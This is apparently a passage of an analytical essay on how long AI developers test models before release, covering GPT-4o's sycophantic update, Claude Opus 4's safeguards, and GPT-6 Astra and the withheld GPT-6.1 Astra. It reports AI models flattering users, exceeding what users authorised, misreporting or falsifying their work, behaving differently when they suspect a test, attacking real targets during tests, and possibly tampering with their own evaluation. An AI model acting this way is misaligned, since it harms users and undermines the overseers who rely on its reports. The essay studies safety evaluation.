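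In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, called it "paper thin". In its fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

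### Too little of the right testing

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions a deadline. People at the company looked at the evidence and judged it good enough, so the information-stopping account applies to this update, though it did not apply to GPT-4o's original launch. It predicts that they would spend a long time testing a routine update, but they stopped with a doubt unresolved.

Another week of testing would have done little harm, because ChatGPT already had a working version of GPT-4o. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a harmful change in its personality could easily do more harm than 33 weeks of delay, which is enough in the worked example to justify a first week of tests. Yet OpenAI describes a choice between releasing the update and withholding it, and does not mention holding it for a week to investigate what the experts had noticed.

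OpenAI could also withdraw the update, which was a reason to test less before release. Watching real users also provides information, and it revealed the problem within two days. But withdrawing a model can't undo what people did with its encouragement. It also didn't end the wider problem, because the *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* points out that ChatGPT was already reinforcing some users' delusions before the update made this worse.

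More testing of the same kind might not have helped. If users like flattery, an A/B test that measures their approval will favour the flattering model, and a longer test will make that result more certain. OpenAI may even have run more mathematics and coding tests than a change of personality needed, while running none for sycophancy. It hasn't published how long it spent on each kind of test.

One failure doesn't show that routine updates usually get too little testing, and this one is well known only because it went wrong. But there were reasons to think the testing was inadequate even before the release. OpenAI didn't want a sycophantic model but had no release test for sycophancy, and experts had told it that something seemed wrong.

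### How large the update seemed

One reply is that releasing the update was a major decision. The information-stopping account concerns how much testing a release needs, and this update needed a lot because delaying it would have done little harm and it would reach 500 million people. On this view, the account predicts that testing would stop early.

A team can act only on its estimate of how large a decision is. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and had not yet made people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a main focus of its safety work.

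Underestimating the stakes is a different mistake from stopping too early given the stakes. The students in the urn experiment could make only the second, because they knew the prize and the price of a ball. Suppose that missing a problem would be 1,000 times as bad as a week's delay, but the team thinks it would be only 100 times as bad. In the worked example, ten weeks of testing would be best, but the team aims for four. With a 5 percent weekly chance of stopping by mistake, it tests for 3.5 weeks on average. Six of the 6.5 missing weeks come from underestimating the stakes.

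An independent second opinion on whether there was enough evidence would raise the average to almost four weeks. Correcting the estimate of the stakes would raise it to 7.6 weeks, even if the team kept making random mistakes.

The reply also makes the account hard to test. If every minor release with too little testing is reclassified as major, no minor release can count against the prediction.

OpenAI said one of the lessons it drew was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". If it applied this literally and ran the full set of tests on every update, it would over-test minor releases as the account predicts, but as a matter of policy.

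### Why some trivial choices take so long

In *Decision Quicksand*, which Descamps and colleagues cite, Sela and Berger (2012) offer a rival explanation. They argue that people take unexpected difficulty as a sign of importance. People expect important decisions to be hard, so difficulty barely changes how important those decisions seem. But when a trivial choice proves hard, they start to feel that it matters more than they thought, and spend longer on it.

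In the first experiment, 121 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, chose a job to do later. Half were told their choice was final, which made it important, and the other half were told they could switch at any time. The easy version of the choice offered two jobs, one better in almost every way, and the difficult version offered four with conflicting advantages. In the second experiment, 264 people chose between two imaginary flights to either an important or an unimportant meeting. The difficult version gave the same flight details as the easy one, but in small, faint print.

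| Average seconds spent choosing | Unimportant, easy | Unimportant, difficult | Important, easy | Important, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 20.2 | 47.8 | 28.8 | 40.5 |
| Flights | 35.9 | 51.3 | 45.2 | 45.0 |

Four jobs take longer to read about than two, which explains part of the first result. The flight experiment is stronger evidence because only the print changed. When the meeting was unimportant, faint print raised people's rating of how important it was to choose the right flight from 3.6 to 5.1 out of 7. When Sela and Berger warned another group that the print might be hard to read, the average time spent on the unimportant choice fell to 37.5 seconds.

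Believing that they have already spent a long time on a decision can also make people spend longer on it. In a third experiment, 261 students imagined choosing a university course while a clock ran beside the options. When the course was unimportant and the print was hard to read, they took 46.8 seconds with a normal clock and 74.9 seconds with one running four times too fast. In Reshidi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people settled for less certainty as time passed.

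These choices took about a minute, and in two of the three experiments they were hypothetical. Sela and Berger also did not measure how long people should have taken. Other research has found that hard-to-read material can make people think less carefully instead.

For AI releases, the information-stopping account predicts over-testing only when a minor update proves unexpectedly hard to judge. An update that looks easy to judge should pass quickly, as the GPT-4o update did after good test scores and a favourable response from users. Parkinson's explanation fits less well, since anyone can have an opinion about a chatbot's tone. The experts' unease is harder to explain, because it should have made the decision seem more difficult and therefore more important. Perhaps the decision seemed that way only to the experts, while the decision-makers saw mostly good results.

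### Minor versions in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card ten days before the sycophantic update began to reach users. A company spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model", according to part of a TechCrunch report reproduced by AllSides (2025). CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, an AI security testing company, had found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse.

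OpenAI had run some tests despite the missing card. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported the model's scores on resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on prompts collected from people but only 0.23 on a harder academic test.

OpenAI documented later minor versions in varying detail. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers GPT-5.2, both describe safeguards largely the same as those for GPT-5. In January 2026 the company changed the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant through its system prompt and announced the change in a short entry in its *Model Release Notes*. GPT-5.5 Instant got its own card in May, but there seems to be no separate card for the change to its style later that month. Thurrott's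 *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* describes that change, based on the release notes.

By August 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more about updates of this kind. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for new versions of two models in ChatGPT, explains which dangerous-capability tests the company repeated and which it skipped. OpenAI had three biology tests for Critical capability and went by the majority result. The first two results fell below the threshold, so the team did not run the third test, which could not have changed the verdict. This is close to optimal stopping if only the verdict matters. OpenAI also skipped the self-improvement tests because the larger model performed much like its July version, which had not reached High.

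The same card contains the closest thing to a sign of over-testing. OpenAI repeated four biology tests for High capability, although the July versions had already reached High and the safeguards were ready. Both new models passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and the safeguards stayed the same. By the team's reasoning for skipping the third Critical test, these four probably had little value either. But question sets like these may be easy to repeat, and the results help track changes between versions.

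OpenAI released the update despite one bad result. In simulated conversations designed to be difficult, 9.9 percent of the larger model's messages broke the rules on self-harm, compared with 3.3 percent for the model it replaced. The company had seen no such increase in experiments with real users, and said it would keep monitoring. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to results from users than to a warning from other tests. This time, however, it had a test for the problem, and it checked users' conversations for harmful responses instead of relying on whether people liked the model.

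OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, covers many tests, including some of whether the models deceive users or ignore restrictions.

Other developers also publish less about small changes than about large ones. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined public documents from nine companies. Six described substantial new testing for major releases, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in how existing models behave. Companies may run tests they don't publish, so this is only indirect evidence that they test minor changes less.

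The rules can also exempt updates that look small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to retest its models before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". A personality change like the one in April 2025 would probably not count as such an update.

The four repeated biology tests are the only clear public sign of a developer testing a small release for too long. Other cases would be easy to miss, because testers with time to spare have little reason to complain to newspapers, as testers with too little time have done.

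## Claude Opus 4, released with the question still open

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 without settling whether the model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. Because of this doubt, it gave Opus 4 the safeguards that a dangerous model would need.

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. All of Anthropic's models before Claude Opus 4 had the baseline protections of ASL-2. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

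Anthropic chose the stronger safeguards before it had tested the finished model. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 safeguards to suffice, but had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next most advanced model at the higher level even if nobody had yet shown this was necessary. It wanted the safeguards ready early, and it expected to find faults in them.

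### What the biology tests found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) covers Opus 4 and a smaller model released with it, Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, in which a low score shows that a model is below a threshold but a high score doesn't prove that it is above. For ASL-3 in biology, the scored tests were:

| Test | Result that would cause concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
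| Helping people plan to acquire a bioweapon | More than 2.8 times the score of people without the model | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks | 50% or more leaves the question open, above 80% suggests danger | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Above |
| Questions about bioweapons | Beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
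| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | No | No |
| Laboratory skills (four question sets) | Human level on all four | Three of four | Approaching it |

Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte also spent three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but both models made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

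The first row comes from a human uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte's graders gave the internet-only group an average of 25 percent, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent. Every participant made at least one critical mistake.

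Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, so Opus 4 passed narrowly. If the group without Claude had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been 2.9 times. With at most ten people in a group, a three-point difference could easily be luck. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

The trial was also better suited to ruling danger out than to confirming it. Anthropic had decided that a model would add significant risk if it raised scores fivefold, but people without the model averaged 25 percent, so even perfect plans would score only four times as high. An alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also impossible to reach if it means the difference between the two groups' average scores, which could be at most 0.75.

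Still, other developers had less evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

Together, the results resembled an urn game in which neither colour has a clear lead. Searches last longest in that position, and Anthropic likewise found that as models get close to a threshold, "it takes longer to determine their status". Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model.

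### A choice the urn did not offer

The students in the urn experiment could only guess one urn or the other. Suppose they had also had a button that paid $17 whichever urn it was. Even at 10 cents a ball, drawing and guessing earns less than $16 on average, so the best strategy would be to press the button without drawing any balls, even though they would then know nothing about the urn.

Strong safeguards give a developer a similar button. In the worked example with a loss of 1,000*c*, where *c* is the cost of a week's delay, ten weeks of testing was best. Now suppose the company releases the model with safeguards from the start, and a discovery during testing would let it prevent any loss that the safeguards don't prevent.

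| Share of the loss that safeguards prevent | Loss still at stake | Best length of testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000*c* | 10 weeks |
| 50% | 500*c* | 8 weeks |
| 90% | 100*c* | 4 weeks |
| 97% | 30*c* | 0 weeks |

Stopping early is therefore harmless only if the safeguards are very good. Safeguards that prevent half the loss are valuable, but they save only two weeks of testing.

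Anthropic's safeguards include filters that need extra computing and sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists. Testing after release can still be worthwhile because Anthropic may learn that it can remove the safeguards, and the company kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2.

Precaution also shifts the burden of hurried testing onto the company. In its announcement of the new safeguards, Anthropic says its policy requires the higher level for any model that it has not determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. If a team runs out of time to make that determination, the company has to apply the extra safeguards, so it has a reason to test for longer if it wants to avoid them.

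### The smaller model

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, without this protection. If the company was wrong to rule out the danger, the model had too few safeguards.

The evidence was less clear-cut than that verdict. Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell between 50 and 80 percent, the range in which Anthropic had said a model would need more evaluation. The uplift figure came from initial results with an earlier, probably less capable version of the model. Anthropic planned more analysis and testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

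The information-stopping account applies to this kind of judgement. Anthropic may have been right, since Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. If Anthropic did stop testing too soon, it did so on the smaller of the two releases, where the account predicts too much testing.

### Where precaution fails

Opus 4's safeguards covered only some dangers. At first, the filters that check its conversations in real time screened only for help with biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them mainly at "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences. Outside testers paid to find such methods had already discovered a few that might work. Anthropic said it had fixes for those and expected to respond to new ones within days or weeks. Its security measures were meant to stop criminals and other non-state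 groups from stealing the model, but not the intelligence agencies of powerful states.

Anthropic expected its first version of ASL-3 to be imperfect. It did not publish an estimate of how much harm the safeguards would prevent, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table above applies to Opus 4.

A developer also needs stronger safeguards to fall back on. Anthropic didn't have to prove that Opus 4 was below the ASL-3 threshold because it adopted ASL-3 anyway, but it still had to rely on tests to show that the model didn't need ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. One expert spent two days probing for help with new kinds of weapon and found little improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models scored clearly below the level of concern on four of six computational biology tasks. A set of creative biology questions had no clear pass mark.

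Anthropic considered Opus 4 far below ASL-4, so responding to doubt with stronger safeguards may have been enough in 2025. But each new model brings the next threshold closer. Once a developer is using its strongest available safeguards, it must respond to doubt by testing further or delaying the release.

A lab can also take a precaution instead of finding out whether it is required. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic considered whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it would not do serious harm by pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic promised to write a report making this case for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. This would let the company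 comply with its policy "without making difficult calls about edge cases".

There is a good argument for this, since nobody is under pressure to conclude that a model falls short when nothing depends on the verdict. But there is also less reason to pay for a good measurement. Anthropic said it would keep improving the tests, and it will need them because the same ability matters for deciding how fast AI development might accelerate. Unlike a filter or a lock, a report that argues a model is safe reduces the danger only if the argument is sound or writing it leads the company to fix something.

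### When models pass every test

Rule-out tests stop being useful once models do well on them. The virology questions with images had reached this point before Opus 4, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet already outscored the experts. Once safe and dangerous models both pass a test, the developer has to build a harder one or rely on something else.

Anthropic could easily rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research if the model scored low enough on its tests. By November 2025, Opus 4.5 had roughly reached those cutoff scores, and the company turned to a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily. None of them thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. Three months later, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 and used the survey and general impressions of the model as its main evidence. Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for cybersecurity,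 but the company reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its existing cybersecurity tests, scoring about 100 percent on the hacking exercises in Cybench.

The survey of 16 people was weaker evidence than it first appeared. The system card disclosed that five of them had not initially given the most reassuring answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become less confident in the model on reflection. It did not need to ask the other 11 whether they had been too relaxed.

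METR examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), completed that April. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. All 16 people could have put the chance at 40 percent and still chosen that answer. Anthropic also told employees, in the survey's title and opening, that their answers would help decide whether the model needed the next level of protection. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even in the follow-up, and it expected Anthropic to correct its summary.

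METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of the model automating an important field. Anthropic could not have had this evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

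Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought ASL-3 was the right level, but said the system for choosing it "has broken down" and that every other developer's system was worse.

Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the software that was testing it and to analyse the results, which made the judgement harder to trust. A model with hidden aims could in principle have interfered with its own evaluation. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and thought the risk small, but warned that rushed teams may accept changes to their code that they don't fully understand.

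### Rulings on biology in 2026

Anthropic later renamed its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. This is close to the ability Anthropic could not rule out in Opus 4. A model at CB-2 could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

In June 2026, 13 months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was uncertain about the next level up. It treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

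Anthropic relied on that decision in July, when it assessed Claude Opus 5 as no more dangerous in this area than Mythos 5 and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Comparing a new model with a stronger one saves a great deal of testing, but it carries over any mistake made about the stronger model. If Mythos 5 had reached CB-2, the comparison would be little evidence that Opus 5 had not. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its public version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards.

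OpenAI's precautionary classification of Astra in August came earlier in the model's life. OpenAI decided on it only the night before announcing it, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessment. If the company had waited until it was sure that Astra was Critical, staff would have worked with the model under weaker controls for almost four more weeks.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

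Few outsiders can judge whether decisions like these are right. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views, and she was writing about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, not biological weapons. She points out that there are no settled ways to measure the risk of losing control. A model may do well on a test of its behaviour because its training taught it to pass such tests.

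Many proposals would have auditors check whether a company's claims are true. Cotra thinks it is too early for this, and that companies and outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, which legal and social barriers rarely let them learn about privately. Independent scientists, who would gain much less than company staff from moving fast, could join the discussion. Readers could also judge whether the evaluators were competent and whether they were too friendly to the company.

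The Opus 4.6 survey supports her argument. "None of the 16 participants" is weaker evidence than it sounds, given what the participants could answer. METR found the problem because Anthropic had shared the questions with it, and anyone could have found the problem if Anthropic had published the questions. Even then, publication of METR's review depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because the company had the right to veto it. Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything from it.

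Openness is harder to justify for biology than for loss of control, because a full account of where a model succeeds and fails in planning a bioweapon might help someone build one. Anthropic therefore keeps some of its thresholds and results secret, though it gives the complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Even Anthropic sees only part of the evidence on nuclear weapons, because the US government agency that runs the tests shares just high-level results and guidance.

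Cotra accepts that some evidence must stay private. METR's own investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face described its methods but did not release its prompts or code. But a company that keeps information about pathogens secret could still publish the wording of a staff survey, how many people gave each answer and how long they had used the model, since none of this would help anyone make a weapon.

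## GPT-6 Astra released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

When OpenAI treated Astra as Critical in August 2026, only its own staff were using the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September, although the model had crossed the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity. By 28 September it had cancelled the launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how that model behaved in tests.

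### Four weeks of cyber tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no total testing time, but the company's announcements suggest that the cyber evaluations took about four weeks. They had been running for a few days on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

Some single attempts took more than a day. In one test, OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used web browser through previously unknown flaws, without advice. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so a team that allowed one day per attempt would have recorded a failure. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack. Astra also broke through an operating system's protections within 12 hours.

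The Critical threshold requires success against "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI describes only these two in detail, so the rating still took some judgement. An outside test alone might have led to a lower rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but that none of its attacks succeeded against a fully hardened target. OpenAI based its rating on the most severe result, which is sensible because the model's failure in one test doesn't disprove its success in another.

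### The search for holes in the safeguards

After Astra was rated Critical, further tests of its cyber abilities could settle little, but OpenAI then had to find out whether its safeguards would hold. The launch can go ahead if OpenAI looks for ways around them and finds none, so someone has to judge how long to keep looking. The information-stopping account can therefore apply even to a model that everyone agrees is dangerous.

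OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying users over the following days, according to its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The public version helps people review and repair code but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to relax these limits for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92 percent of requests for such proofs with the wider access and 2.4 percent without it. Because the model can write these attacks, the public's protection depends on the refusals and identity checks working.

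OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The system can pause or end a conversation, but OpenAI warns that harm may occur before it does so.

OpenAI ran automated attacks on the model and its safeguards to look for jailbreaks. One part of this work used the equivalent of running a single A100, a common AI chip, for 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. Through the attacks, OpenAI found new ways to get the model's help with writing exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

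OpenAI doesn't say how long those companies had or why it considered the search complete. It would help to know when testers found each jailbreak. Stopping was probably reasonable if they found most in the first few days and none in the last two weeks, but probably not if they were still finding them at a steady rate.

The biology rating also depended on tests not finding Critical capability. OpenAI rated Astra High instead because it scored below the limit on all four tests the company now uses for that level. The closest score was 0.53, and 0.60 would have caused concern. Three of the tests were new, and OpenAI called its limits preliminary.

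### What outside testers found

| Tester | Subject | Testing time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Not published | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 |
| SecureBio | Biology | Not published | 57.8% on virology questions, the highest SecureBio had seen |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days | Falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one task, down from 36% |
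| AISI | Unauthorised attacks, ease of monitoring | Partly "limited" | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| Four private companies | Jailbreaks | Not published | None that met OpenAI's criteria |

Apollo had three days, a fifth of the time METR had with o3, but it completed 10,000 runs and found 17 falsifications, a rate of 0.17 percent. At that rate, 100 runs, the number it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, would have had an 84 percent chance of showing none. This supports OpenAI's earlier argument that automation lets testers learn more in less time.

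Even so, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing period was short and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test. It did so in 41 percent of samples at one high setting and 51 percent at the highest. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, and running the same task another 10,000 times would not remove that doubt.

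AISI tested Astra in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 12 percent of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 0.4 percent when they ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI had tested a similar tendency and got a much better result. It gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an off-limits shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol seriously tried to use the shortcut 55 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But AISI's full report, quoted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

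Astra may have attacked the targets in AISI's exercise because it realised they were fake. AISI's Robert Kirk was still concerned, because the model was unsure and sometimes attacked targets it had described as real. AISI was still running experiments to settle this question when OpenAI released Astra, and it had run short of time to test how well people could monitor the model during long tasks.

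### The model OpenAI withheld

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer event.

Kanchwala's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether the model stayed within what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

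Each fault makes the other more dangerous. If an agent deletes the wrong files but admits it, the user may be able to restore them, but if it hides the deletion, the user may not notice until the backups are gone. A model that works better without human help adds to the danger because people will leave it alone for longer.

OpenAI hasn't said how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was, or what standard it was measured against. This matters because GPT-6 Astra had set a high standard. In one of OpenAI's coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 Astra had misreported twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, it would still have done so half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. Jackson's account suggests a more serious problem, since he writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than "previous models", in the plural.

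### What the cancellation says about stopping

The cancellation shows that AI companies don't always cut tests short before a major launch or ignore the results. The company changed GPT-6.1's launch date because of its tests, although it had earlier limited GPT-4o's tests to meet the planned launch date.

But any sensible rule would end the search after a bad result, so we can infer little from this case about how long OpenAI would have continued if the results had been good.

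In the worked example, a week of tests has a 30 percent chance of finding a real fault, so a team that plans ten weeks will find it 97 percent of the time and a team that plans two weeks will find it 51 percent of the time. Learning that a team found the fault therefore multiplies the odds that it had the longer plan rather than the shorter one by only 1.9. If the fault is so common that a week of tests finds it 90 percent of the time, the discovery is almost no evidence of which plan the team had.

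OpenAI also gave up fairly little by canceling the launch. It had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than four weeks, so customers already had a strong model and lost only the improvement. The fallback plan for GPT-4o had the same advantage. A company with nothing else to sell would find it harder to withhold a model over the same results.

### Conduct and capability

Both tests that GPT-6.1 failed measured conduct, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-6, which had Critical capability, and withheld GPT-6.1 because it behaved worse.

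A company can respond to a dangerous ability by limiting who may use it and blocking harmful requests. Those measures do little when an honest user asks for something harmless and the model itself oversteps. Monitoring can catch some of these cases, but OpenAI regards it as an extra layer and the model's own good behaviour as the main protection. The same lapse also does more damage in a more capable model, so a model that can break into well-protected systems has to respect limits more reliably than one that can't.

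In 2025, after withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to block releases over problems such as deception. It did so when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is not evidence that OpenAI tests thoroughly for biological or cyber capabilities.

Conduct tests can also give results much faster than tests for difficult abilities. A program can run thousands of short tasks overnight and compare the new model's failure rate with the old one's, but Astra needed 29 hours for its first successful attack on the browser. A company could therefore be good at catching a decline in conduct and still stop testing too early when it looks for a rare or difficult ability.

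### Trying again with the next version

According to Jackson, OpenAI said it would keep building on the model underlying GPT-6.1 while working on the faults that had stopped its release.

Better scores on the same two tests would be weak evidence that a later version no longer had the faults. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. He wants evidence that the improvement holds in other situations.

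Chance can mislead a company too. Suppose a faulty model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If the company makes and tests five versions without fixing the fault, the chance that at least one passes is 41 percent. Because the company stops at the first pass, a test that is rarely wrong about any one model may still let a faulty one through.

This is a stopping problem across versions of a model. As in the urn game, a mistaken "fail" leads to another try, while a mistaken "pass" ends the search. New tests for each version would help with both problems, as long as the developer doesn't use them in training. OpenAI built several of its conduct tests for GPT-6 Astra after it finished training the model.

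### A costly month for a bad release

When OpenAI made the decision, another incident would have been unusually damaging. During the summer, its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems. They had also accessed medical data held by the Australian government, and Jackson writes that OpenAI seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks. On 27 September the Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models as reports of rogue agents mounted. The company was also publicly calling on the industry to "pace" AI development, and releasing a model it knew overstepped its limits would have made that call look insincere.

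Incidents like these can make a company bear more of the harm its models cause, through lost customers, lawsuits and new laws. In the worked example, a lab that bears a tenth of a loss of 1,000*c* should, in its own interest, test for four weeks. If scandal raises its share to half, it should test for eight. OpenAI's caution in September may therefore fade once public attention moves on.

Incidents also showed that testing can itself be dangerous. Willison quotes AISI's paper on an evaluation in late July, in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts, sometimes against real people and organisations. The most serious case involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI knew of no resulting harm. OpenAI reported two unsanctioned actions by GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests. To measure that model's full ability, AISI had switched off the model's cyber filters and given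 it internet access, but had not told it exactly how it could use that access.

The worked example counts delay as the only harm from testing. If the expected harm from accidents during tests equals the harm from delay, the best test length for a loss of 1,000*c* falls from ten weeks to eight. Better isolation would lengthen it again, though a test without internet access may reveal less about what a model does in real use.

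Cancelling the launch also had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models and that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He uses this to argue against the suspicion that OpenAI staged the cancellation for publicity. His argument is reasonable, although a company can lose money in the short term and still gain a reputation for caution.

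### Who should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He argues that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to keep its own agents under control, and that any company gains from having the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI stays careful, its rivals may use the delay to get ahead. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

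Several scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre agree at least in part. Barez welcomed the cancellation and called for independent oversight, but warned that companies might capture the regulation for their own benefit. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants enforceable rules led by governments, and thinks talk of slowing down distracts from them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He also said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

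OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows its position most clearly. Outsiders tested the model and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, but the company's leaders determined that the safeguards were sufficient. One argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows an unreleased model best and can act on a worrying result the same day. It can also withhold a model that breaks no rule, whereas a regulator might have had no legal ground to block GPT-6.1 Astra for being somewhat less honest than the model before it.

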